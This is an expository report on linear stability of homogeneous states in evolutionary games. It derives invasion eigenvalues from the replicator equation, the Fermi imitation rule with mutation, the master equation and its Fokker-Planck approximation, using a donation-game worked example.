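# Testing whether a uniform population resists invasion: linear stability in evolutionary games with mutation and network payoffs

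## The question: can a few newcomers spread in a uniform population?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact using different strategies, and in which strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. It took hold in biology, where Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why males of the same species, though capable of killing each other over a mate or a territory, mostly wrestle, push or threaten instead. They imagined a population in which nearly every animal fights in the same way, added a few that fight differently, and worked out which kind would leave more offspring. Biologists, economists and physicists have since applied this approach to bacteria, social norms and cooperation between strangers.

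A population is in a *homogeneous state* when everyone plays the same strategy. We call this shared strategy A, the resident, and the newcomers' strategy B, the mutant. A mutant may carry a changed gene or be a person who tries something new. Let $x$ be the fraction of mutants, so that $x=0$ is the homogeneous state of residents. The question is whether a few mutants die out or multiply.

### Payoffs and the donation game

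When two players meet, each earns a payoff that depends on both strategies. With two strategies, A and B, there are four possible payoffs: $a$ for A against A, $b$ for A against B, $c$ for B against A, and $d$ for B against B. Suppose residents play A and mutants play B. While mutants are rare, almost every opponent is a resident, so a resident earns about $a$ and a mutant about $c$. Most of the classical theory reduces to comparing these two payoffs.

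In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost $s$ to give the other player a benefit $v$, with $v>s>0$, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of two people who each have a blood factor that the other lacks. If both donate, each gains $v-s$; if only one does, the donor loses $s$ and the recipient gains $v$. Refusing saves $s$ whatever the other person does, yet both are better off if both donate than if both refuse. The game is therefore a form of the prisoner's dilemma, and it remains a benchmark for models of how cooperation evolves, as in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026). Most papers write $b$ for the benefit and $c$ for the cost, but this report uses $v$ and $s$ because $b$ and $c$ already denote payoffs.

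With defectors as residents and cooperators as mutants, the payoffs are:

| Payoff | Who earns it | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | a resident meeting a resident | $0$ |
| $b$ | a resident meeting a mutant | $v$ |
| $c$ | a mutant meeting a resident | $-s$ |
| $d$ | a mutant meeting a mutant | $v-s$ |

### From payoff to growth

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes two ways payoff can change the make-up of a population. In the genetic interpretation, payoff is reproductive success and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. In the cultural interpretation, individuals copy others who are doing better, which takes very little intelligence because they need not understand why the strategy works.

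Both routes can lead to the same equation. Suppose that each individual produces copies of itself at a rate equal to its payoff. The number of mutants then grows at the rate $\pi_B$, the average payoff of a mutant, while the whole population grows at the rate $\bar\pi$, the average payoff of everybody. The mutants' *share* therefore grows at the difference between the two:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x\,(\pi_B-\bar\pi)=x(1-x)(\pi_B-\pi_A).$$

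This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced into game theory in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978). A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. If individuals meet at random, $\pi_A=(1-x)a+xb$ and $\pi_B=(1-x)c+xd$. Imitation yields the same equation when players copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. (Traulsen and Hauert, like many others, let $x$ be the share of A, which reverses the signs.) The equation also applies beyond games. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive it for anything that copies itself and trace part of its history to work on the first self-replicating molecules.

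In the donation game, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often, so a defector earns $xv$ on average and a cooperator earns $xv-s$. The cooperator earns $s$ less at every mix of strategies, which gives $dx/dt=-s\,x(1-x)$. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting mix, however large $v$ is.

### A small invasion, linearised

The factor $x(1-x)$ is zero at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so both homogeneous states are rest points, where nothing changes, for any payoffs. This is because, without mutation, nobody can inherit or copy a strategy that no one is playing. A rest point may therefore be fragile. In the donation game, a population made up entirely of cooperators is at rest, but a few defectors will spread through it.

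What matters is stability. The state $x=0$ is stable against a small invasion if every sufficiently small share of mutants stays small and shrinks back to zero. To check this one need not follow the whole path of $x$. Very near zero a smooth curve is almost indistinguishable from its tangent, so one can replace the right-hand side of the equation by a straight line through the origin with slope $\lambda$ and drop every term in $x^2$ or higher powers. (At $x=0.01$, $x^2$ is only $0.0001$.) What remains is

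$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\lambda x,\qquad x(t)=x(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

Under this linear approximation (linearisation), the mutants decline exponentially if $\lambda$ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive. With $\lambda=-1$, a 1% minority falls to 0.368% after one unit of time; with $\lambda=+1$, it grows to 2.7%. For the donation game with $s=1$, the full equation has an exact solution, which gives 0.370% rather than the approximate 0.368%.

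For the replicator equation the slope is easy to read off. As $x$ goes to zero, $1-x$ goes to 1, $\pi_B$ to $c$ and $\pi_A$ to $a$, so

$$\lambda=c-a.$$

This number, $\lambda$, is the *invasion eigenvalue*. Larger models need several quantities to describe the newcomers, such as how many there are and how tightly they cluster. In those models a matrix replaces $\lambda$, and its eigenvalues are the growth rates along the directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The state is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. With a single variable, $\lambda$ is the only eigenvalue.

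This test only covers small groups of newcomers. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, analyzes the stag hunt, in which two hunters who cooperate get 5 each, a hunter who pursues a stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. In a population of hare hunters $a=3$ and $c=0$, so $\lambda=-3$ and a few stag hunters disappear quickly. But when a fraction $x$ of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns $5x$ on average, so stag hunters take over once they exceed three fifths of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call such a threshold the invasion barrier. A negative eigenvalue guarantees that the barrier exists, but the barrier may be low.

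### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price had a test for invasion before anyone had written the replicator equation. They roughly defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as one such that, if most of the population adopts it, no mutant strategy would do better. Their exact definition for two strategies is that A is an ESS if $a>c$, or if $a=c$ and $b>d$.

The second part covers ties, where a mutant does exactly as well against residents as residents do against each other. Nothing then holds the mutants back, so they may become more common by chance. Once they begin to meet one another, $b$ and $d$ start to matter.

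Game theorists had an older and weaker notion, the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching alone. Here it requires only $a\ge c$. A strict Nash equilibrium requires $a>c$. The ESS lies between them:

| Payoffs | $\lambda$ | Status of A | A few mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a>c$ | negative | strict Nash, ESS | die out |
| $a=c$, $b>d$ | zero | Nash, ESS | die out, slowly |
| $a=c$, $b=d$ | zero | Nash, not ESS | drift |
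| $a=c$, $b<d$ | zero | Nash, not ESS | spread, slowly at first |
| $a<c$ | positive | neither | spread |

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why being at a Nash equilibrium isn't enough to resist invasion. Two players earn 2 each if both choose the mutant strategy and 1 each otherwise, so $a=b=c=1$ and $d=2$. The residents are at a Nash equilibrium and $\lambda$ is zero, but the replicator equation is $dx/dt=x^2(1-x)$, which is positive for $0<x<1$. Starting from 1%, the mutants take about 50 units of time to double, then about 25 to double again. Linearisation misses this growth because the equation has no linear term.

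Maynard Smith and Price overlooked a tie in their own example. They simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies, scoring 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Against Hawk, which always fights dangerously, another Hawk averaged −19.5, while Mouse, which retreats at the first dangerous move, averaged +19.5. So $\lambda=39$, and Hawk is not an ESS. They classed Retaliator, which fights by convention unless provoked, as an ESS because no strategy did better against it. But Mouse never provokes, so a Retaliator and a Mouse behave alike, and all four payoffs between them are 29.0. Retaliator therefore fails the exact definition given later in the same paper. By their own figures, once Mouse exceeds 7% of the population, a fourth strategy that probes for weakness and exploits it displaces Retaliator as the main type.

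The definition of an ESS involves no equation of motion, but with two strategies it agrees exactly with the dynamics. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that $x=0$ is stable under the replicator equation exactly when the two-part condition holds. With three or more strategies, an ESS is still stable under the replicator equation, but Taylor and Jonker constructed a three-strategy game with a stable mixture that is not an ESS. They also argued that exact ties are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs removes them. For most games, then, the sign of $c-a$ is enough to determine whether a few newcomers can spread in the classical theory.

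### Finite numbers, recurring mutation, neighbours

That answer assumes an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and change in proportion to payoff differences, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) set out in *Evolutionary game theory*. Dropping any of the first three assumptions changes the question, but the last matters least here. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a result of the mathematician Ross Cressman, by which any smooth rule that always gives the strategy with the higher payoff the higher growth rate has the same linearisation at a rest point, up to a positive factor. Switching to another such rule therefore changes the speed of an invasion but not its direction.

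In a finite population, an invasion can start with a single mutant, and chance may eliminate it despite an advantage or let it take over despite a disadvantage. Because its growth rate doesn't determine the outcome, we calculate the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's descendants replace everyone else. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, note that even a lone cooperator among defectors has a small chance of surviving. Payoffs also differ slightly from those in an infinite population because individuals don't play against themselves. In the donation game, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* derives a cooperator's shortfall of $s+v/(N-1)$ in a population of $N$.

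Without mutation, a finite population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and stays that way, as in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025). If new mutants keep appearing, neither state is permanent, so it makes sense to measure how common each strategy is over the long run. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) counts cooperation as favoured when its average frequency exceeds one half.

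If players on a network both interact with their neighbours and imitate them, a mutant's imitators end up next to it. Mutants can then meet each other often even while they are very rare in the population as a whole, so $d$ matters from the start and comparing $a$ with $c$ is no longer enough.

### The running example

The worked example is a donation game in which defectors are the residents and cooperators the mutants, with cost $s=1$, selection intensity $w=0.1$, population size $N=100$ and mutation rate $\mu=0.001$. At each step chance picks one individual. With probability $\mu$ that individual changes strategy at random, whatever the payoffs. Otherwise it compares its payoff $\pi_f$ with the payoff $\pi_r$ of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

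$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w(\pi_f-\pi_r)}}.$$

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco adopted from statistical physics. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) combines it with random mutation in the same way, on a network. Together these rules give all the transition probabilities needed for the master equation, which describes how the probability of each population state changes from step to step.

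The parameter $w$ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At $w=0$, an individual copies the one it looks at with probability 0.5 whatever their payoffs, and at very large $w$ the better-paid strategy almost always wins. At $w=0.1$, with a payoff gap of 1, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it with probability 0.475, and a cooperator who looks at a defector copies it with probability 0.525. This is weak selection, since cooperation does worse in every comparison but only by a small margin. A mutation occurs about once every 1,000 steps, during which each of the 100 individuals updates ten times on average.

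The benefit $v$ can take any value greater than $s$. In an infinite, well-mixed population it cancels out of the payoff gap, and with $N=100$ it adds only $v/99$. It can matter much more when payoffs come from neighbours.

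## Writing the model as a master equation

The copying and mutation rules of the worked example describe what one individual does in one step. To test for invasion, we need to know how the whole population changes in one step. When everybody meets everybody at random, individuals with the same strategy are interchangeable, so the number of mutants $i$, with $x=i/N$, is enough to describe the population. Only one individual updates in each step, so $i$ rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. We can therefore write the model as two functions, the probability $T^+$ that $i$ rises and the probability $T^-$ that it falls.

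A population of 100 interchangeable individuals has 101 possible states, but the number is much larger when individuals differ. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) give each player its own payoffs, so they have to track each player's strategy, which takes $2^N$ states. They solved their model exactly for up to eight players and simulated larger populations.

### Two transition probabilities

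At each step chance picks a focal individual, the one who may change strategy. The count of mutants can rise only if this individual is a resident, which has probability $1-x$. A resident can become a mutant in two ways. It mutates with probability $\mu$. Otherwise it looks at a role model, who is a mutant with probability $x$, and copies that mutant with probability $\gamma(B\text{ over }A)$. Adding the two routes, and doing the same for a focal mutant, we get

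$$T^+=(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)\,\gamma(B\text{ over }A)+\mu(1-x),$$
$$T^-=(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)\,\gamma(A\text{ over }B)+\mu x.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the Fermi probability from the worked example, so $\gamma(B\text{ over }A)$ and $\gamma(A\text{ over }B)$ add up to 1.

*Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2012) gives the same formula for any number of strategies, with a mutating individual equally likely to switch to any of the other strategies.

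With $w=0.1$ and a payoff gap of 1 (leaving out the small $v/99$), a lone cooperator among 99 defectors gives the following probabilities. Without mutation, the number of cooperators rises with probability 0.00470 per step and falls with probability 0.00520. With mutation at $\mu=0.001$, the probabilities are 0.00569 and 0.00520, so a rise becomes more likely than a fall. Selection is as strong as before, but 99 defectors can mutate and only one cooperator can. With two or more cooperators, a fall is more likely than a rise.

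When no cooperators are left, $T^-=0$ and $T^+=\mu$, so the state is absorbing if $\mu=0$. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) gives this as the reason for adding mutation to an imitation model.

Published models differ in small conventions that change the numerical results. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, a mutating player draws its new strategy from all strategies, including its current one. With two strategies, half of these draws change nothing, so the effective $\mu$ is half the stated value. Foster and colleagues don't let an individual pick itself as a role model, which replaces $x$ by $i/(N-1)$ and makes copying about 1% more frequent at $N=100$. Some versions let either member of the pair copy the other. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) point out in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*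 that this doubles the speed of the process and multiplies the noise by $\sqrt2$.

### Choosing an update rule

The Fermi function is one of several ways to turn payoffs into transition probabilities. The oldest in common use is the Moran process, from population genetics. An individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, $f=1-w+w\pi$, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. In the local update rule, a focal individual compares itself with one role model, as in the Fermi rule, but the copying probability is a straight line in the payoff difference. Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, sets the three side by side. Without mutation, and in the notation of the worked example, they are:

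| Rule | $T^+$ divided by $x(1-x)$ | Allowed $w$ | $dx/dt$ in an infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | $\dfrac{1-w+w\pi_B}{1-w+w\bar\pi}$ | 0 to 1, if fitness stays positive | $x(1-x)\,\dfrac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{1-w+w\bar\pi}$ |
| Local update | $\dfrac12+\dfrac{w}{2}\,\dfrac{\pi_B-\pi_A}{\Delta\pi_{\max}}$ | 0 to 1 | $x(1-x)\,\dfrac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{\Delta\pi_{\max}}$ |
| Fermi | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$ | any $w\ge 0$ | $x(1-x)\tanh\dfrac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{2}$ |

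Here $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff in the population and $\Delta\pi_{\max}$ the largest payoff difference the game allows.

The Moran process is a natural model of genes but an awkward model of people, because individuals make no decisions in it. It also compares each individual with the whole population at once, which Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, call perfect global information. They proposed the local update rule as an alternative that compares only two individuals, although, as Claussen notes, each still earns its payoff by playing against everyone. The local rule is attractive because it gives exactly the standard replicator equation in a large population, up to a constant change of time scale.

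Negative payoffs limit how large $w$ can be in the Moran process. In the donation game with $s=1$, a lone cooperator earns $-1$ and has fitness $1-2w$, so $w$ must stay below 0.5. The Moran process also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. At $w=0.1$ the cooperator has fitness 0.8 and the defectors 0.9, so $T^-/T^+$ is 1.125. Adding 10 to every payoff lowers the ratio to 1.056, even though the payoff differences are the same. Under the Fermi rule the ratio is $e^{0.1}=1.105$ in both cases. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that, in general, adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the Fermi process unchanged, and multiplying them all by a constant is the same as multiplying $w$ by it.

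This is one of the two main reasons to use the Fermi rule. The other is that its one parameter, $w$, covers every strength of selection. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco chose the rule because less successful individuals sometimes replace more successful ones, and in a finite population such accidents can decide the outcome. A Moran process with fitness $e^{w\pi}$ also accepts negative payoffs, and its ratio $T^-/T^+$ is identical to that of the Fermi rule.

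*Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats the linear and Fermi rules as members of one family, in which the copying probability never falls as the role model's advantage grows. The family also includes a rule that never copies anyone worse off, under which the timing of each change is random but payoffs determine its direction. This rule has no proper weak-selection limit because its graph has a kink at a payoff difference of zero.

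In a single population with two strategies, the choice between the Moran and local rules mainly changes the speed of the dynamics, as Cressman's result suggests. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma in 2005 with 200 players, 10% of them defectors at the start, and $w=0.9$. Defectors took over under both rules, but much faster under Moran. The denominator in the Moran equation changes the speed, and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) confirms that it does not move any fixed point or change its local stability, even with mutation.

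With two interacting populations, the choice of update rule can reverse the result. The 2005 paper also treats Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", in which faithful or philandering males meet coy or fast females, and each side's best strategy depends on what the other is doing. Because males and females have different average payoffs, their dynamics run on different time scales, and no single rescaling of time removes the difference. Under the local rule, every finite population spirals away from the mixed equilibrium, but under the Moran rule, a population above a critical size spirals towards it.

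Checking a model's formulas is safer than relying on its name. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (2026) uses the name "Moran process" for the scheme of the worked example, a random flip with probability $\mu$ and a Fermi comparison otherwise. The Wright-Fisher process is a different kind of model because it replaces the entire generation at once. The number of mutants can then jump by any amount, so two transition probabilities per state are no longer enough.

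### Four things called noise

The word "noise" covers at least four different things in this literature, and they have different effects on a rare mutant.

| Source | Set by | Can it bring back a missing strategy? | In a very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in imitation | $w$ | no | remains, as weaker selection |
| Spontaneous strategy change | $\mu$ | yes | remains, as a steady pull towards an even mix |
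| Chance in a finite population | $N$ | no | fades as $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Random payoffs | size of the payoff shocks | no | remains if a shock hits everyone with the same strategy |

An imitation error occurs when, for example, a defector copies a cooperator who earns less. Demographic noise, the chance variation in a finite population, comes from the random choice of who updates and whom they look at, and would exist even if everyone earned the same. Random payoffs differ from both because the game itself changes from one moment to the next. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, give the example of squirrels storing nuts, where a harsh or mild winter favours one habit across the whole population. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) calculates the transition probabilities for each state of the environment and then averages them.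 *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (2026) shows that payoff fluctuations can protect a population from mutants even when the average game is neutral.

"Noise-driven mutation" means spontaneous strategy change, which occurs at rate $\mu$ regardless of payoffs. The name is a little misleading because, as Traulsen and colleagues stress in their 2006 paper, mutations mix the strategies and are not themselves a source of fluctuations. In a large enough population, the fraction of updating individuals who mutate is predictable. The randomness of mutation shows up only when the population is small.

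Mutations occur at the same rate however bad the new strategy is, whereas mistakes that lower a player's payoff become rare when selection is strong. Consider introspection dynamics, in which a player ignores everyone else's strategy, compares its payoff with what it would have earned using the other strategy, and switches with the Fermi probability for that difference. A defector who considers cooperating in the donation game would lose exactly $s=1$, so it switches with probability 0.475 at $w=0.1$ and about 0.00005 at $w=10$. Mutation at $\mu=0.001$ is far rarer than such mistakes in the first case and about twenty times more common in the second.

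Introspection also has no absorbing states, even with $\mu=0$, because a player can adopt a strategy that nobody is playing. Neither does aspiration dynamics, in which a player who earns less than it hoped for becomes more likely to switch. If everyone defects, earns nothing and hopes for 1, each player who updates starts cooperating with probability 0.525 at $w=0.1$. A uniform population breaks up at once under rules like these, so it makes little sense to ask whether it resists a few newcomers. In the donation game under introspection with $\mu=0$, each player cooperates 47.5% of the time in the long run, whatever the others do.

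Foster and colleagues argue that introspection suits populations whose members differ, since a strategy that works for a rich player may not work for a poorer neighbour. They also proved that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in the same population, and mutation favours neither strategy, then cooperators can't average more than half the population in the long run under the Moran or Fermi rule. They tested this on a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that is multiplied by $r$ and shared equally. When $r>N$, each contributor gets back more than it put in, so contributing is in its own interest. None of the 28,000 parameter sets for either rule gave more than half cooperation, while under introspection 90% of the sets with $r>N$ did. Even when $r>N$, players who copy others switch to defecting because they see defectors earning more, though they would earn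 more themselves by cooperating.

### The master equation

Let $p_i$ be the probability that there are $i$ mutants now, and $p_i'$ the probability that there are $i$ after the next step. Write $T^+_i$ and $T^-_i$ for the transition probabilities when there are $i$ mutants. The count can be $i$ after the step because it was $i$ and stayed there, because it was $i-1$ and rose, or because it was $i+1$ and fell. Hence

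$$p_i'=\big(1-T^+_i-T^-_i\big)\,p_i+T^+_{i-1}\,p_{i-1}+T^-_{i+1}\,p_{i+1}.$$

The master equation tracks the probability of each possible number of cooperators, and it is exact for the model. If there is one cooperator now, after one step there are two with probability 0.0057, none with probability 0.0052 and still one with probability 0.9891. Repeating the calculation gives the distribution at any later time. For $N=100$ the master equation is a system of 101 linear equations, which a computer solves immediately.

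The master equation gets harder to solve numerically as the number of strategies grows. With $N=100$, there are 5,151 states for three strategies and about 4.6 million for five. Even when the numerical results are easy to get, we can't tell from them how the result depends on $N$, $w$ and $\mu$. We want a differential equation for that.

### From steps to a smooth equation

The standard method is the Kramers-Moyal expansion, which physicists use to approximate a process of many small jumps by a continuous one. Traulsen and colleagues applied it to games with two strategies in 2005 and extended it in 2006 to any number of strategies and to mutation. For two strategies, the expansion takes four steps.

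1. Change the units. Use the fraction $x=i/N$ and the time $t=\tau/N$, so that each individual updates once on average per unit of time. Replace the probabilities by a density, $\rho(x,t)=Np_i$, with $p_i$ taken at time $t$. Neighbouring states are now $1/N$ apart, and the master equation reads

$$\rho(x,t+\tfrac1N)-\rho(x,t)=(\rho T^+)(x-\tfrac1N)+(\rho T^-)(x+\tfrac1N)-\rho\,(T^++T^-).$$

2. Treat $\rho$, $T^+$ and $T^-$ as smooth functions and expand them around $x$. For any smooth $F$,

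$$F(x\pm\tfrac1N)\approx F(x)\pm\frac1N F'(x)+\frac{1}{2N^2}F''(x).$$

The left-hand side becomes approximately $\frac1N\,\partial\rho/\partial t$.

3. Collect terms by size. Those without a factor of $1/N$ cancel. Those with $1/N$ contain the difference $T^+-T^-$, because the two jumps point in opposite directions. In those with $1/N^2$ the sign of the jump drops out, leaving the sum $T^++T^-$.

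4. Multiply by $N$ and drop everything smaller. The result is the Fokker-Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x)\rho\big]+\frac12\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[b^2(x)\rho\big],\qquad a=T^+-T^-,\qquad b^2=\frac{T^++T^-}{N}.$$

The function $a$ is the drift, meaning the systematic part of the change, as in physics (geneticists use "drift" for the random part), and $b^2$ is the diffusion. In one step the number of mutants changes by $T^+-T^-$ on average, and the average squared change is $T^++T^-$. One unit of time contains $N$ steps of size $1/N$, which gives a mean change of $a$ in $x$ and a variance of $b^2=(T^++T^-)/N$. Strictly, the variance should also have the squared mean subtracted, but in the worked example that correction is at most a thousandth of the total.

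The Fokker-Planck equation describes a whole cloud of possible populations. For a single population we can write the equivalent Langevin equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a(x)+b(x)\,\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian white noise of unit variance, a random push that is independent from one moment to the next. To follow a path on a computer, one repeatedly adds $a\,\Delta t$ plus $b\sqrt{\Delta t}$ times a random number from the standard normal distribution. Each update is independent of the previous ones, so $a$ and $b$ take their values at the start of each interval (the Itô convention).

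Now insert the Fermi probabilities. The difference between $\gamma(B\text{ over }A)$ and $\gamma(A\text{ over }B)$ is a hyperbolic tangent, and their sum is 1. Therefore

$$a(x)=(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)\tanh\!\Big[\frac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{2}\Big]+\mu(1-2x),$$
$$b^2(x)=\frac{(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)+\mu}{N}.$$

The noise no longer depends on the payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues (2012) show that this holds for every pairwise rule in which the two copying probabilities add up to a constant. It fails for the Moran process, where the noise must be calculated separately for each game.

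In the worked example, with $N=100$ and 10% cooperators, $a=-0.0037$ and $b=0.030$. Over one unit of time, selection and mutation together remove about 0.4 cooperators on average, while chance typically changes the count by about three in either direction. With $N=10{,}000$, the expected loss is 37 cooperators and the typical random change is about 30. With $N=1{,}000{,}000$, the expected loss is about 3,700 and the typical random change is about 300.

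### The infinite population and the mutation term

As $N$ grows, $b$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and only the drift remains:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)\tanh\!\Big[\frac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{2}\Big]+\mu(1-2x).$$

*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) describes the replicator equation, the corresponding equation without mutation, as a model of the most probable state of the finite process. This is a useful way to read such limits, since any one finite population may behave differently.

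For small $w$ the hyperbolic tangent is almost equal to its argument, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx\frac w2\,x(1-x)(\pi_B-\pi_A)+\mu(1-2x).$$

This equation approximates $1-\mu$ as 1. With $\mu=0$ it is the replicator equation, running at $w/2$ times its usual speed. At $w=0.1$ and a payoff gap of 1, linearizing the hyperbolic tangent introduces an error of less than 0.1%. At large $w$ the error is large, because the hyperbolic tangent levels off at $\pm1$ and the size of the payoff gap no longer matters.

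The mutation term is the rate at which residents turn into mutants, $\mu(1-x)$, minus the rate at which mutants turn back, $\mu x$. It pushes the population towards an even mix. At $x=0$ it equals $\mu$, so the homogeneous state is no longer a rest point, and an invasion eigenvalue has to be calculated at a nearby state.

The name "replicator-mutator equation" covers two versions of this type of equation. Here individuals mutate spontaneously, at any moment. In the version that Traulsen and colleagues derived from the Moran process in 2006, mutation happens at birth, and the term becomes $\mu\,[(1-x)f_A-xf_B]/\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the average fitness. The fitter type has more offspring and so produces more mutants. The two versions agree when both types have equal fitness. *Instability in Evolutionary Games* uses a similar scheme, in which each newcomer picks a role model and, with a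 fixed probability, does the opposite. The 2006 paper notes that, for general mutation patterns, no rule based only on payoff differences leads to the standard replicator-mutator equation. Imitation models that use the Fermi rule therefore usually include the additive term $\mu(1-2x)$.

### When mutation is too rare for the approximation

The expansion assumed that $\rho$ is smooth, which poorly describes a population that spends long periods with no mutants. In the worked example, the next cooperator takes ten units of time on average to appear in a population of defectors, and $x$ then jumps from 0 to 0.01.

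The Langevin equation replaces this waiting and jumping with continuous random fluctuations. At $x=0$ the drift is $\mu$ and the noise is $\sqrt{\mu/N}$, which are 0.001 and 0.0032 in the worked example. Over one unit of time, the noise is larger than the drift whenever $\mu<1/N$. Half of the random changes are negative, so they can take the number of cooperators below zero. This is impossible in a real population, so a simulation needs an extra rule at the boundary.

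In a 2012 paper, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert compared the long-run strategy frequencies from the Langevin equation with those from individual-based simulations, running each for $10^{10}$ time steps. They used a rock-paper-scissors game with a stable mixture of all three strategies and $N=100$. The two methods agreed very well for $\mu$ at or above roughly $1/N$, but below that the discrepancy grew as $\mu$ fell. They explain that a finite population gets stuck on the boundary, where at least one strategy is missing, for times that the continuous description can't reproduce.

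With no mutation, the agreement was excellent again, even in small populations. The noise then vanishes at the boundary, so a path that reaches it stays there, as it does in the finite population. The disagreement therefore arises at small but nonzero mutation rates, where the population stays at a boundary for a long time but eventually leaves, and it sets in gradually. In the 2006 paper, the distribution for two strategies with equal payoffs still matched the simulations closely at $N=100$ and a mutation rate of 0.005, which is half of $1/N$.

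Where the approximation holds, it is much faster than simulation. For three strategies without mutation and $N=10{,}000$, one data point took 1,418 hours by simulation and 49 minutes with the stochastic equation. When $\mu$ is far below $1/N$, one can instead treat the population as jumping between homogeneous states, because each mutant's line nearly always dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears.

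In the worked example, $\mu$ is a tenth of $1/N$, which is too small for the Langevin equation to be reliable. But the master equation has only 101 states, so there is no need to approximate it.

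## Linearising an infinite, well-mixed population

The simplest test uses the limit equation for an infinite population. Call its right-hand side $F(x)$. Without mutation it is

$$F(x)=x(1-x)\tanh\!\Big[\frac{w(\pi_B-\pi_A)}{2}\Big].$$

Since $\pi_B-\pi_A$ tends to $c-a$ as $x$ goes to zero, the slope of $F$ there is

$$\lambda=\tanh\frac{w(c-a)}{2}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as its argument, so $\lambda$ has the sign of $c-a$ at every positive selection intensity, as in the replicator equation. The value of $w$ affects only how fast mutants spread or die out, and $\lambda$ can't fall below $-1$ because a mutant gets on average one chance per unit of time to switch back.

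In the running example, $c-a=-1$ and $w=0.1$, so $\lambda=-0.04996$. A small group of cooperators halves every 14 units of time and shrinks tenfold in 46.

Comparing $c$ with $a$ makes sense only if a type's success depends on its average payoff across the population. Veller and Rajpaul (2012), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, studied populations in which individuals meet in random pairs and both offspring of a pair take the type of one parent, with probability proportional to what that parent earned in the encounter. Two A parents have A offspring whatever they earn, so $a$ has no effect. A rare mutant's share is multiplied by $2c/(b+c)$ in each generation, and mutants spread if $c>b$. For example, in a stag hunt, two cooperators might get 4 each and two defectors 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Under the Fermi rule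 a few defectors die out among cooperators because 3 is less than 4, but under Veller and Rajpaul's rule their share grows by half every generation because 3 is more than 1.

### One eigenvalue for each mutant strategy

Suppose now that there are $n$ strategies. From the transition probabilities that Traulsen and colleagues gave in 2012, the share of strategy $j$ changes in an infinite population as

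$$\frac{dx_j}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,x_j\sum_k x_k\tanh\frac{w(\pi_j-\pi_k)}{2}+\mu\,\frac{1-n x_j}{n-1}.$$

Set $\mu=0$ again and let nearly everyone play A. The terms in which one mutant strategy meets another contain a product of two small numbers, so they disappear in the linear approximation. Only the encounter with residents remains:

$$\frac{dx_j}{dt}=\lambda_j x_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\tanh\frac{w(c_j-a)}{2},$$

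where $c_j$ is the payoff of mutant $j$ against a resident. The Jacobian, the matrix that lists how strongly each share's growth responds to each other share, is diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the $\lambda_j$. One can therefore test the mutants one at a time. If each of them fails alone, they also fail together, so long as all of them are rare.

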